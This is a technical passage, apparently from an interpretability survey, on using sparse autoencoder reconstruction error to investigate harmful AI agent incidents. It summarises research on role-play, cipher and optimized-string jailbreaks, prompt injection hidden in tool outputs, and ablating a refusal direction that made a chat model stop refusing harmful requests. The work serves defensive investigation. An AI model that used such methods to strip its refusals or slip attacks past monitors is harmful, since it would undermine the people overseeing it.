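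Another weakness comes from the length of the input vector. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a bound for autoencoders that use the ReLU function. The same argument applies to an SAE. For any fixed set of active features, the reconstruction is a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector, $\hat{x} = Gx + c$, and so:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \leq \lVert I - G \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert + \lVert c \rVert$$

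The largest possible error thus grows roughly in proportion to the length of $x$. Short vectors tend to have small errors whether or not they are familiar, and image classifiers tend to produce shorter activations on unfamiliar images. In Zhou's tests, with a classifier trained on a standard set of small photographs, the raw error on activations had an AUROC between 0.075 and 0.823 on five sets of unfamiliar images. On the worst set, the unfamiliar image had the larger error in only 7.5% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Dividing the error by the length of the activation raised the AUROC to 0.981 on that set and to at least 0.948 on the others. This is a good reason to base percentiles on the normalized error, although extremely long activations distort it in the other direction.

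More recent work with sparse dictionaries has moved away from using reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers, a vision transformer and the older ResNet-50. Their method computes the cosine similarity between a new image's active features and the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. It averages this similarity over the layers and treats a low result as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. After training, the method uses only the encoder and never computes a reconstruction.

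The familiar images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar ones came from eight sets with other content and three sets of altered ImageNet images. On the eight sets, the method's average AUROC with the vision transformer was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven established detectors. That detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. With ResNet-50, the method's average was only slightly higher (0.896 against 0.893). Its AUROC ranged from 0.986 on handwritten digits to 0.726 on a deliberately difficult collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method also accepted 84% of the images in the difficult collection.

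These results provide little evidence about language models, and Karmacharya and colleagues name the restriction to images as their main limitation. The method also requires a list of classes with a stored average for each, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

### Tests on language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a related idea on text. They trained a small model with 25 million parameters on simple children's stories, and trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. They then added single typos to a chosen share of the words. Since the stories contained practically no typos and the model read text letter by letter, the misspelled versions were new to both the model and the SAEs. Their "energy score" combines reconstruction error with the activity of rare features:

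$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x) \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on one token in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, while one active on half of them gets a weight of zero. Suresh and colleagues compared the score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The AUROC values were:

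| Detector | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score performed best, but the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no dictionary, was close behind. At 20% misspelled words, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they probably respond to different things and an investigator could use both. Activation length would take even less compute, but the comparison didn't include it.

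Suresh and colleagues don't score the reconstruction error separately, so its contribution is unclear. According to their formula, the first term equals 1 on a typical token, but the average score on clean stories was 527.9. The second term would then supply almost all of the total, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the two terms as similar in scale. They also limited the study to SAEs with an L1 penalty, because the method needs an L0 that can vary.

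The test was easier than an investigation in several ways. Its scores were averages over whole passages, whereas an investigator often wants to judge a single token. The best threshold also depended on the kind and severity of the change, which an investigator wouldn't know in advance. With 80% of words misspelled, a threshold two standard deviations above the average flagged 99.8% of the altered passages and 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations flagged only 0.2% of the clean passages, but it also flagged fewer of the altered ones, 88.6%.

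The scores for clean and misspelled stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model trained on varied text, than in the small model. With an existing SAE for layer 19, the average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 when 80% of words were misspelled. Suresh and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to typos in Llama's training data.

An investigator can run a similar comparison on the incident token by computing its Mahalanobis distance, activation length and normalized error, each as a percentile of ordinary tokens. If all three are high, the activation itself is unusual. If only the normalized error is high, the dictionary more likely has a gap, which may involve content that is ordinary for the model. The typo experiments can't separate these cases because the small model and its SAEs were trained on the same stories, whereas a deployed model has usually been trained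 on far more kinds of text than its dictionary.

### False alarms and misses

Harmless text can easily get a high score. Suresh and colleagues also ran Shakespeare and modern poetry through the small model. Shakespeare had an average energy score of 600.4, higher than the 568.7 for stories in which half the words contained typos. The poetry averaged 558.0. Both scores correctly reflected that the model had never seen such writing, but unfamiliarity isn't evidence of danger. In an agent's transcript, a rare programming language or an unusual file format could also raise the score without being related to the harmful command.

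Reconstruction error can look normal even when the dictionary misses something important. Suppose an activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and the dictionary normally leaves a squared error of 15, for a normalized error of 0.15. Now add a component with a squared length of 1 that determines what the model does next, such as one that represents whether the user wants to keep or delete a directory. If the component is at right angles to everything else and the dictionary misses it completely, the squared error rises only to 16 and the normalized error to about 0.158. If the errors of matched reference tokens are roughly normally distributed around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the token moves from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, which no sensible threshold would flag.

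The component can still control the output because later layers respond to its direction as well as its length. A neuron whose input weights have a length of 10 and point along the component receives an input of 10 from it, and nothing from any part of the error perpendicular to the component. The sparsity penalty encourages such omissions because it discourages weak features regardless of how much later layers depend on them.

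Unfamiliar content can also raise L0 while the error stays normal. In the small model, passages with a typo in every word activated almost 30% more distinct features than clean ones. When both L0 and the error are normal, the dictionary did about as well as usual on that token, but it may still have missed the part of the activation that led to the harmful command.

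## Chat-template tokens and models tuned for dialogue

Template tokens need their own reference set because dictionaries often reconstruct them badly and published error figures often leave them out. They occur in every chat model transcript, and the model starts each reply from one of them.

### What a chat template adds

A base model continues any text it receives, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations. The chat model still receives a single list of tokens, so software wraps each message in a fixed pattern, the chat template, which marks who is speaking and where a turn ends. In Gemma 2, a conversation opens with a start-of-text token, a start-of-turn token, the word "user" and a line break. The user's message follows, then an end-of-turn token, a line break, another start-of-turn token, the word "model" and a final line break. The model then writes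 its reply.

One message comes with nine template tokens. Four are special tokens, which never occur in ordinary writing, and the other five are common words and line breaks. A filter that removes special tokens therefore leaves more than half of the template in place.

The first four tokens are the same in every conversation. Since an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, these four have the same activations every time, apart from rounding. The five tokens after the message are also the same every time, but their activations vary because attention brings in information from the message. The last of them matters most, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that token. By the final layer, that one activation has to contain everything that influences the choice of this word.

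If an agent has a fixed system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), the prompt's tokens also have the same activations in every session. An investigator can therefore check a replay by comparing its reconstruction errors on the fixed opening with those from ordinary sessions. The errors should match to within rounding, and any larger difference means that the template, the system prompt or the model version has changed.

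### Extreme activations at the start of a text

The fixed opening is also where the longest activations tend to be. In 2024, researchers compared three base models with their chat versions, using activations from a middle layer of the residual stream. They rescaled the activations so that the average length was the square root of the number of entries. They then counted the tokens above a threshold in about 100,000 tokens from the Pile:

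| Model | Threshold | Tokens above it | Which tokens they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.05% | All start-of-text |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% start-of-text, 71% others within the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 300 | 0.19% | All start-of-text |
| Gemma v1 2B chat version | 300 | 0.19% | All start-of-text |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 0.19% | 63% start-of-text, 26% first line break, 11% paragraph symbols |
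| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 200 | 0.22% | 53% start-of-text, 46% line breaks |

The thresholds differ in strictness. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 entries and an average length of 64 after rescaling, so a threshold of 200 is about three times the average. The threshold is about 1.6 times the average for the Qwen models and almost seven times for the Gemma models.

An SAE trained on one version of a model failed on chat-template tokens when applied to the other version. Although these tokens made up less than 1% of the text, they inflated the average error and L0. In splicing tests, the damage also spread beyond these tokens, probably because later tokens attend to the start of the text. The researchers therefore excluded them from most of their results.

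The test text had no chat template, so the table doesn't show how large the activations of turn markers are. Lieberum and colleagues report that the tokens before the user's message have much larger activations than others. They trained a small set of SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using ordinary documents wrapped in the template. They left the opening tokens out of training because their activations are so large and the tokens never change, but kept the template tokens that come after the document. Leaving out the opening tokens is sensible for an investigation, since they can't contain anything about a particular request. However, the later template tokens followed web pages and other documents, few of which resemble something a user would ask.

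### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat version

Because training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, most public suites cover mainly base models. Nearly all incidents involve chat models, so an investigator may have to use a dictionary trained on the base model.

The 2024 experiments suggested that an SAE trained on a base model often works on its chat version. For each model, the researchers trained one SAE on the base version's activations and another on the chat version's, both using the Pile. When they spliced each SAE into Mistral-7B-Instruct at layer 16, the loss was nearly identical, although the base model's SAE used more features. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. For Gemma v1 2B, the base model's SAE failed on the chat version, probably because fine-tuning had changed this model's weights unusually far. Comparing the weights of the two versions is therefore a good first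 check, since it takes little compute and doesn't require a dictionary.

These results call for caution because the researchers removed the extreme tokens first and measured success as the share of lost accuracy that the SAE recovered relative to setting the activation to zero. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation at zero, so an SAE that raised the loss by 0.17, or 10%, would still recover 98% by this measure.

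They also tested the two Mistral SAEs on about 50 instructions and the chat model's replies. Both reconstructed this text less accurately than text from the Pile. Their results remained close, especially in loss, so the unfamiliar kind of text appeared to matter more than the difference between the models. Even the SAE for the chat model was trained only on Pile text.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Splicing in SAEs from the base model raised the loss almost as little as using those from the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. The base-model SAEs would miss these new features, which would raise the FVU but hardly change the loss.

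A small rise in loss is less reassuring than it looks, because the loss is averaged over ordinary replies. A feature that affects only whether the model complies with dangerous requests barely changes that average. If this explanation is right, the higher FVU may be the better warning.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic measurements in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, covering six models and three depths in each. To separate the effects of the text and the model, they measured each SAE's FVU in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on conversations and the chat model on conversations. As a benchmark, they also trained SAEs on the chat models using conversations.

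Moving from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The text again mattered more than the model. The base model's SAEs were about 9% worse than the SAEs trained on the chat models, even though they were trained on four times as many tokens. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For an SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on web text, a total rise of 8% could bring the FVU to 28% or 21.6%.

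The Qwen2.5 models barely showed the effect. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. Because the size of the penalty depends on the model family, an investigator can't assume a standard correction. These figures exclude start-of-text and end-of-text tokens, so they are of little use for judging the positions with the longest activations.

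### Same features, different use

A base model's dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations well and still mislead an investigator about what they mean. Galichin and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens of web text through each pair of models and kept the tokens where the two activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, they computed two ratios. The first compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

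$$ER = \frac{MSE(x_{chat},\ \hat{x}_{chat})}{MSE(x_{chat},\ x_{base})}$$

$MSE$ is the mean squared difference, and $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the base model SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE captures some of what is specific to the chat model. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The second ratio, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means the models share about 18 features, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new contexts, which they call feature drift. The ratio would be more informative with a baseline for how many features change after a random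 disturbance of the same size, because small changes can also push features in or out of the top 100.

The labels in a base model's dictionary usually come from texts the base model processed, so a label may be wrong if the feature is active in other contexts in the chat model. Before trusting a label, an investigator can check it against new example texts collected from the chat model.

### Training dictionaries on dialogue

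The 2024 experiments also included an attempt to repair the base model's SAE for Mistral-7B by continuing its training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, this time without removing the extreme ones. The repaired SAE was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer features. This shows that a little extra training can fix the SAE's handling of extreme tokens, but not that it improves accuracy on conversations, because the training and test text came from the Pile. The researchers also didn't check whether the features were still easy to interpret.

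Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied template tokens directly in *Breaking the Block*. SAE developers usually join unrelated documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a token's activation may contain information from the document before it. Li and colleagues argue that this does more harm in chat models, where a reply depends closely on the instruction before it. Their alternative, FAST, wraps each conversation in the model's own template and processes it separately.

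They trained SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, with about 41 million tokens each, in three ways: on blocks of pretraining text, on blocks of conversations and with FAST. They then measured the squared error on 5,000 other conversations, once for all tokens and once for special tokens only. For the ReLU SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the abstract gives errors of 0.65 for FAST and 5.20 for pretraining text. The body of the paper also gives 1.51 for blocks of conversations. These numbers are base-2 logarithms and apply only to special tokens, which the abstract doesn't mention. Converted back to squared error per activation entry, the results are:

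| Training method | Special tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of pretraining text | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Blocks of conversations | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The SAE trained on pretraining text had 23 times the error of the FAST SAE on special tokens, but only 1.5 times the error across all tokens. At layer 4 of the same model, the factors were about 455 and 4.

An investigator who chooses a dictionary by its average reconstruction error can pick one that is much worse on special tokens such as turn markers. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the smaller ReLU SAE trained on blocks of conversations had a lower error than the FAST one when averaged over all tokens (1.4 against 1.6), but its error on special tokens was more than four times as high (2.3 against 0.5).

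Most of the improvement in the table comes from training on conversations, and processing them separately adds a smaller gain. In other models, separate processing helps more. At layer 4 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, switching from pretraining text to blocks of conversations lowered the error on special tokens only from 14.1 to 9.7, while FAST lowered it to 0.2. Position may be part of the reason. Every Qwen test conversation begins with a turn marker. In a block, the marker usually appears in the middle, where its activation may have a much smaller norm. Blocks would then give an SAE few large-norm examples of the marker to train on. Li and colleagues show that unrelated text before a conversation makes the training signal noisier, but they don't test whether position matters.

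FAST also performed better in most splicing tests. When reconstructions from its SAEs replaced the model's activations, the loss changed by at most about 0.5%. With SAEs trained on blocks, the change reached 51% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but was at most about 2% for the 7B model. A large error at special tokens therefore doesn't always change the average loss much.

Even the FAST SAEs changed the model's predictions more at template positions than elsewhere. For an SAE at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average KL divergence was about 0.000026 over all tokens and 0.00057 over special tokens, roughly 22 times as much. Limiting FAST to 2,048 tokens, the same as the blocks, barely changed these values, so longer conversations don't explain its advantage.

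The value for all tokens is about 4,400 times smaller than the 0.114 measured for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same kind of site. The SAE with the smaller value uses JumpReLU, and its squared error is about 17,000 times smaller than that of the ReLU SAE trained with FAST at the same layer. The JumpReLU SAEs may therefore use very many features per token, which would make them accurate but of little use to an investigator. This can't be checked from the error tables because they don't list L0. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each feature using the five texts that activated it most strongly. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of the FAST features followed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for SAEs trained on the two kinds of blocks.

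For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues start each chat SAE from the finished SAE for the base model and continue training on conversations. The user prompts come from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the matching Gemma model writes the replies, so the activations come from the model's own style of writing. Starting from the base SAE also makes it easier to compare the two versions feature by feature. Every dictionary in the suite has a chat version, whereas the first Gemma Scope suite had chat SAEs for only three layers of one model. An investigator working with Gemma 3 therefore rarely needs to use a base model's dictionary for a chat model.

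The published error figures for both suites exclude special tokens, so the investigator has to measure the error on turn markers separately, even with a dictionary trained on conversations.

### Decisions at template positions

Reconstruction errors on template tokens may matter because the model seems to use these tokens for more than keeping track of turns. The best evidence comes from studies of refusal. Galichin and colleagues recorded layer 15 activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on the last template token before the reply. They subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The resulting direction distinguishes the two kinds of request, even though the token is always the same line break.

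They then tested whether the direction affects behavior. They rebuilt it from the 64 features that were more active on harmful requests, though the rebuilt direction only roughly matched the original (cosine similarity 0.51). When they removed it from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they added it, the model refused about half of 100 harmless requests. Another 64 features, chosen from the base model's activations, had far weaker effects, and the two sets shared only 5 features.

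This shows that the last template token carries information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. It doesn't show that the decision depends on this token alone, because the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token and added it at every token. Changing the activation only at the template position would test this more directly.

Li and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They strengthened features linked to special tokens while chat models answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate increases made the answers more relevant and engaging, while large increases made them repetitive. Template features can therefore influence an answer, but large changes to many other features might also produce repetitive text.

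A very high error on one token hardly changes the average for a long transcript, so the investigator should separately report the error on the last template token before each of the model's turns. The investigator should compare it with the error on the same token at a similar turn in ordinary sessions. If the normalized error is 0.90 in both, the incident is not unusual in this respect, but the dictionary misses most of the activation at this position in every conversation. Finding no relevant feature there would then be almost no evidence about why the model replied as it did.

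## Code, tool outputs and jailbreak text

Besides template tokens, an agent's transcript contains program code, command output, web pages and sometimes text written by an attacker. The evidence is mixed on whether dictionaries reconstruct text worse when it is unlike ordinary prose. They seem to handle foreign languages, misspelled words and unfamiliar writing styles worse, but splicing did the least damage on computer-generated mathematics. A literature search found no published error figures for tool outputs or jailbreak prompts.

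### Code and structured text

Code contains long runs of spaces, nested brackets and names that a programmer invented for a single project. Structured formats such as JSON repeat a few symbols and field names many times. Both are common on the web, so a dictionary trained on pretraining text has probably processed a lot of each.

Lieberum and colleagues compared how well the Gemma Scope SAEs work on eight parts of the Pile: Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, forum comments, code from GitHub, proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl) and DeepMind Mathematics, a set of program-generated exam-style questions and answers. For each part, they spliced SAEs into Gemma 2 2B and 9B and recorded the rise in next-token loss. The rise was smallest on the mathematics and largest on Europarl. They suggest that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl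 is hard because it is multilingual and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. They didn't test either explanation.

GitHub code is the part of the data closest to an agent's work, but its results appear only as curves in a plot, without numbers or discussion. Other parts had the best and worst results, so code presumably falls in between.

The same error raises the loss less where the model is already certain, so a small rise in loss doesn't have to mean a small error. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 in a formulaic passage and 0.5 in ordinary prose, and the error lowers the token's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other tokens combined) by 0.5 in both. The loss rises by about 0.006 in the formulaic passage and by 0.28 in the prose, more than 40 times as much. Exam answers in a fixed format are highly predictable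 in places, so this effect could account for part of the good result on mathematics. To find out whether a dictionary reconstructs code well, the investigator also needs the normalized error.

There is still a good reason to expect small errors on some repetitive text, since training favors the directions that lower the loss most over the whole training set. With an L0 penalty, a direction that has strength $a$ on a fraction $q$ of tokens, and doesn't overlap with other directions, lowers the average loss by:

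$$q\,(a^2 - \lambda)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and a pattern at the end of code lines occurs on one token in 1,000, with a squared strength of 50. Adding its direction to the dictionary lowers the average loss by 0.04. A second pattern comes from a rare logging tool and occurs on one token in a million, with a squared strength of 200. Adding its direction lowers the average loss by 0.00019, about 1/200 as much, so it probably won't get a feature. The dictionary will then reconstruct the common pattern well and miss most of the rare one whenever it occurs.

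Standard syntax may be easier to reconstruct than prose, while a company's internal log format may be hard even though it is just as regular. Repetition within a transcript doesn't help if the dictionary's training text contained nothing similar. If a log repeats one line 500 times and the dictionary lacks a feature for it, the investigator gets the same high error 500 times and should count it as one finding.

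### Tool outputs

A tool output is text that a program returns to an agent, such as a directory listing, an error message or the contents of a web page. In many agent incidents, the harmful action follows a tool output, and an attacker may have hidden instructions in it. But a search found no measurements of reconstruction error on JSON, logs, web pages or agent transcripts.

Dictionaries have probably processed similar text, but in a different setting. A JSON file in a code repository is a document on its own, while in a transcript it follows a system prompt, a user's request and a command, and attention brings information from all of these into its activations. The activations may also represent things that hardly matter in a plain document, such as whether the text contains data to read or instructions to follow. Training on conversations may not fill this gap, because the public collections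 developers use consist mainly of user prompts and replies.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) involves a similar mismatch. It examines models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad data. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using 1,024-token passages from pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with fine-tuned versions of the model. They still found features that control the harmful behaviour, so a dictionary can be useful on text it wasn't trained for. However, this is a TopK SAE, which activates a fixed number of features per token, so only the reconstruction error would show whether it represented conversations less well.

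Without published figures, an investigator has to measure the usual error on tool outputs from the system's own logs. To find out whether a high error comes from the tool output itself or from the text before it, the investigator can run the output again after ordinary text of the same length, so that its position stays the same. Suppose a directory listing has a mean normalized error of 0.35 in the transcript. If the error is 0.34 after ordinary text, the listing itself is hard to reconstruct, and directory listings from any source can serve as a reference set. If the error drops to 0.18, the preceding conversation accounts for much of it, and the reference set needs complete agent sessions.

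Averaging reconstruction error over a whole tool output can hide the error on the few tokens that matter. A web page in JSON form may contain thousands of brackets and field names and one English sentence instructing the agent to delete files. The investigator should compare the tokens of that sentence with English sentences in other tool outputs, such as product descriptions or code comments. Comparing them with all JSON tokens would mostly show the difference between words and brackets.

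### Role-play jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which place the original request inside other text, from re-writer attacks, which paraphrase it. For a wrapper attack, an investigator can run the request with and without the surrounding text and compare the reconstruction error on the tokens they share. A paraphrase leaves no shared tokens to compare, so the investigator has to use harmless prompts in the same style as the reference set.

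Many jailbreaks are fluent English, for example a request disguised as part of a story. Dictionaries are trained on plenty of fiction, so there is no obvious reason for any one sentence to have a high error. Combining a story with a dangerous request is less common, but a dictionary may reconstruct that well too. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the ordinary autoencoders they studied learned to rebuild each part of an image separately, which would let them reconstruct new combinations of familiar parts. In their experiments, this happened only when the compressed version of the image had many dimensions. An SAE also builds its reconstruction by adding up parts, so a successful jailbreak could have a normal error.

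Suresh and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements on such prompts. They ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts, most of them fluent role-play, through Llama 3.1 8B, and a second language model judged that 4,571 (46%) had succeeded. The researchers recorded the layer 19 activation on the last token of each prompt and applied an SAE with 65,536 features, which the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

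Successful jailbreaks activated more features on that token than failed ones. Of the 100 features that correlated most strongly with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed prompts 5.3. This second result is partly circular, because Suresh and colleagues chose those features for their correlation with success. A classifier that used only the number of additional active features was right about 68% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing that the jailbreak failed.

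Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as a sign that successful jailbreaks are unfamiliar to the model. The extra features may instead reflect the reply that the model is preparing on the last token of the prompt. A refusal is often a stock sentence, whereas a story needs characters and a plot, so a model that is about to comply may have more to represent. Harmless requests for stories would help to separate these explanations, but the study deliberately compares jailbreaks only with one another. It also doesn't report the reconstruction error for them. More active features usually mean a smaller error, so it is unclear whether the error was higher or lower on successful jailbreaks.

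In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to the average for failed jailbreaks. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.09%. This supports a link between these features and compliance. However, the fine-tuning changed attention weights in the layers before layer 19, so it may also have changed the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain.

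### Encoded text

Attackers sometimes disguise a request with a cipher, unusual notation or deliberate misspellings. The literature search found no error measurements for ciphers or unusual notation, so the closest evidence comes from tests with typos. When Suresh and colleagues misspelled 75% of the words in the questions of a multiple-choice knowledge test, the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 10% and its accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%. They also report higher reconstruction error on misspelled text in the small model, but give no separate figures for it.

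A cipher could have a much larger effect than typos, because typos leave most of a sentence readable and a cipher may leave none of it. The effect could also occur in a different place. If the model has to decode the request first, the request's meaning may appear only in later layers or on tokens after the encoded passage. A small error on the encoded tokens would then be weak evidence of what the model understood. The investigator should also check the features and the error on the tokens that follow, including the last template token before the reply.

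### Optimized nonsense strings

Some attacks append a short string of tokens found by an automated search, which keeps changes that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string usually reads as nonsense, and a dictionary's training data will rarely contain anything similar. Because the search selects strings only for their effect on the output, that effect may depend on directions the dictionary has not learned.

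Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how splicing affects such attacks. They inserted existing SAEs into one intermediate layer in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and used about 218 harmful requests per model and condition. Splicing lowered the median success rate from 55% to about 19% for the GCG search method, and from about 19% to just under 10% for the BEAST search method.

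The paper isn't entirely clear about which strings produced these figures. The main text describes strings optimized against the model under test, so the strings for the spliced model would come from a search with the SAE in place. A figure caption describes strings transferred from the unmodified model. If the main text is right, the drop shows that splicing makes successful strings harder to find. If the caption is right, splicing disabled strings that had already worked. The second case is closer to an investigation, where an attacker would have optimized the string against the deployed model.

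Another test separates the two directions. It used SAEs of different sparsity, all with about 16,000 features, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These are the attack success rates at each average L0:

| Attack string | L0 of 11 | L0 of 36 | L0 of 68 | L0 of 138 | L0 of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized without SAE, tested with it | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Optimized with SAE, tested without it | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

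Strings optimized without the SAE succeeded on about 46 of 218 requests when the most accurate SAE in the table was inserted, but on only about 2 when the sparsest was. Strings optimized with the SAE in place had to work through its reconstruction, and many also worked on the unmodified model. So such an attack can work through SAE features, but an attack on the unmodified model may partly depend on what the reconstruction leaves out.

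The first row has other possible explanations. A reconstruction with only 11 features per token probably damages the model's abilities in general, which could prevent harmful answers as well as harmless ones. Optimized strings are also fragile, and some known defences work by randomly changing the prompt, so any disturbance of similar size might stop the attack, whatever the error vector contains. If splicing stops a jailbreak in a replay, the investigator still needs to compare it with a random disturbance before concluding that the attack depended on the unexplained part.

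Saiyed and colleagues also tested 1,500 jailbreak prompts from three public collections, which can be used without access to the model's internals. Splicing lowered the success rate on all three collections, so the effect is not limited to optimized strings. The size of the reduction varied with the prompts and with the method of judging the replies. These success rates do not measure the reconstruction error on the attack text.

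An SAE's features may also be unreliable on adversarial text. Saiyed and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues (not the team that developed FAST), who found that small changes to an input can manipulate these features. An investigator can check for this by changing a few tokens of the text and keeping only the versions that still make the model misbehave. If a suspect feature is active in the original but in few of these versions, it probably isn't necessary for the attack.

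### Evidence by input type

The table lists the closest available measurement for each kind of input. Most concern the number of active features or the effect of splicing, not the reconstruction error.

| Input type | Direction of the effect | Size | Model and dictionary | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic mathematics | Smallest rise in loss after splicing among eight kinds of text | | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope SAEs | Moderate for loss, weak for error |
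| Multilingual text (Europarl) | Largest rise in loss after splicing among the same eight | | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope SAEs | Moderate for loss, weak for error |
| Code from GitHub | Presumably between the two | | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope SAEs | Weak |
| Tool outputs | | | | None found |
| Misspelled text | More active features | About 10% more with 75% of words misspelled | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 SAE trained on conversations | Moderate for L0, weak for error |
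| Role-play jailbreaks | More active features when the attack succeeds than when it fails | | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 SAE trained on conversations | Weak, without harmless prompts for comparison |
| Ciphers and unusual notation | | | | None found |
| Optimized nonsense strings | Lower attack success after splicing | Median success rate about 65% lower (GCG) and 50% lower (BEAST) | Six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, one SAE each | Moderate for attack success, none for error |

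## Late positions in long contexts

An agent's transcript is much longer than the passages that developers train dictionaries on. The activation on a token late in a session can carry information from many more files, messages and commands than one near the start. Many dictionaries had no such late tokens in their training data. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used passages of 256, and Lieberum and colleagues used passages of 1,024. In a transcript of 50,000 tokens, 98% of the tokens come after position 1,024.

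### Error over the first 1,024 tokens

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss by token position for SAEs with about 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. The loss starts close to zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it is almost flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. For the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more gradually. Other models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave curves of similar shape.

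Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLPs mostly process local patterns such as short word sequences. The error probably starts low for a simpler reason. The activation on the first ordinary token depends only on that token and the start-of-text token, so it has at most one value for each entry in the vocabulary, and the common values recur very often in training.

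Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which avoided the steep part of the curve. Because the curve is steep at the start of a text, an investigator who matches reference tokens by position needs narrow ranges there and can use wider ones after a few hundred tokens.

The plotted loss is a squared error, so part of the rise could come from a change in the size of the activations. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and the first position by far the easiest by normalized error. They suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. Despite the low error at the first position, replacing its activation with the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than at other positions, in layers where that activation has an extremely large norm.

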